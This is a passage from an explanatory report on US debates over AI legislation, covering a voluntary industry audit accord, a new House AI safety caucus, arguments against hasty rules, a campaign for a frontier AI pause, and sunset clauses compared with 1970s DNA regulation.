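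A voluntary agreement can weaken the case for a law, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did in 1977. But violating those guidelines could mean losing a federal research grant, and the accord has no comparable penalty. It covers outside audits, which California's law lacks, and companies can adopt it much sooner than Congress could pass a bill. The coalition that wrote to the Senate two weeks earlier had already made the main objection, that companies decide how far such commitments go. The accord will be easier to judge when the auditors publish something or a company refuses them access.

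Some members of both parties are preparing for the next incident. In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. As an informal group, the caucus cannot hold up or advance a bill, but it plans to help write AI legislation. When an AI system fails, it also plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out quickly what went wrong. That could shorten the time that legislators have only the company's account of an incident.

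### The case against haste

Speaker Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Opponents most often add that heavy rules would help China, and Trump sees American AI as vital to global competition and the stock market. Opponents can also point out that there is little recorded harm and that the July attack killed no one. A federal power to halt models could also seriously damage the economy if officials used it on a false alarm.

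The recombinant DNA scare and the long dispute over the 1962 drug law both give this position some support. Several of the new AI bills would create agencies or bans that later legislators might find hard to undo.

Liccardo replies that Congress made the opposite mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. Johnson's warning is also less persuasive because House members spent most of the autumn campaigning instead of studying the bills. And the charge of haste fits a ban on superintelligence better than it fits the FRONTIER Act. Legislators in three states had already debated and passed most of the Act's main duties, but nobody has tried to enforce a superintelligence ban, and even its supporters define superintelligence in more than one way.

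In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to stop all frontier AI development. The campaign costs at least $1 million and is modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would first have to pass a law to impose the pause, unless the companies agreed to stop voluntarily.

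The June draft's audit and transparency duties and its limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Paul Rogers and Harley Staggers had proposed a similar time limit in their 1978 DNA bill. An expiry date lets legislators act on uncertain evidence without making the rules permanent, but it also lets opponents end the rules without passing a repeal.
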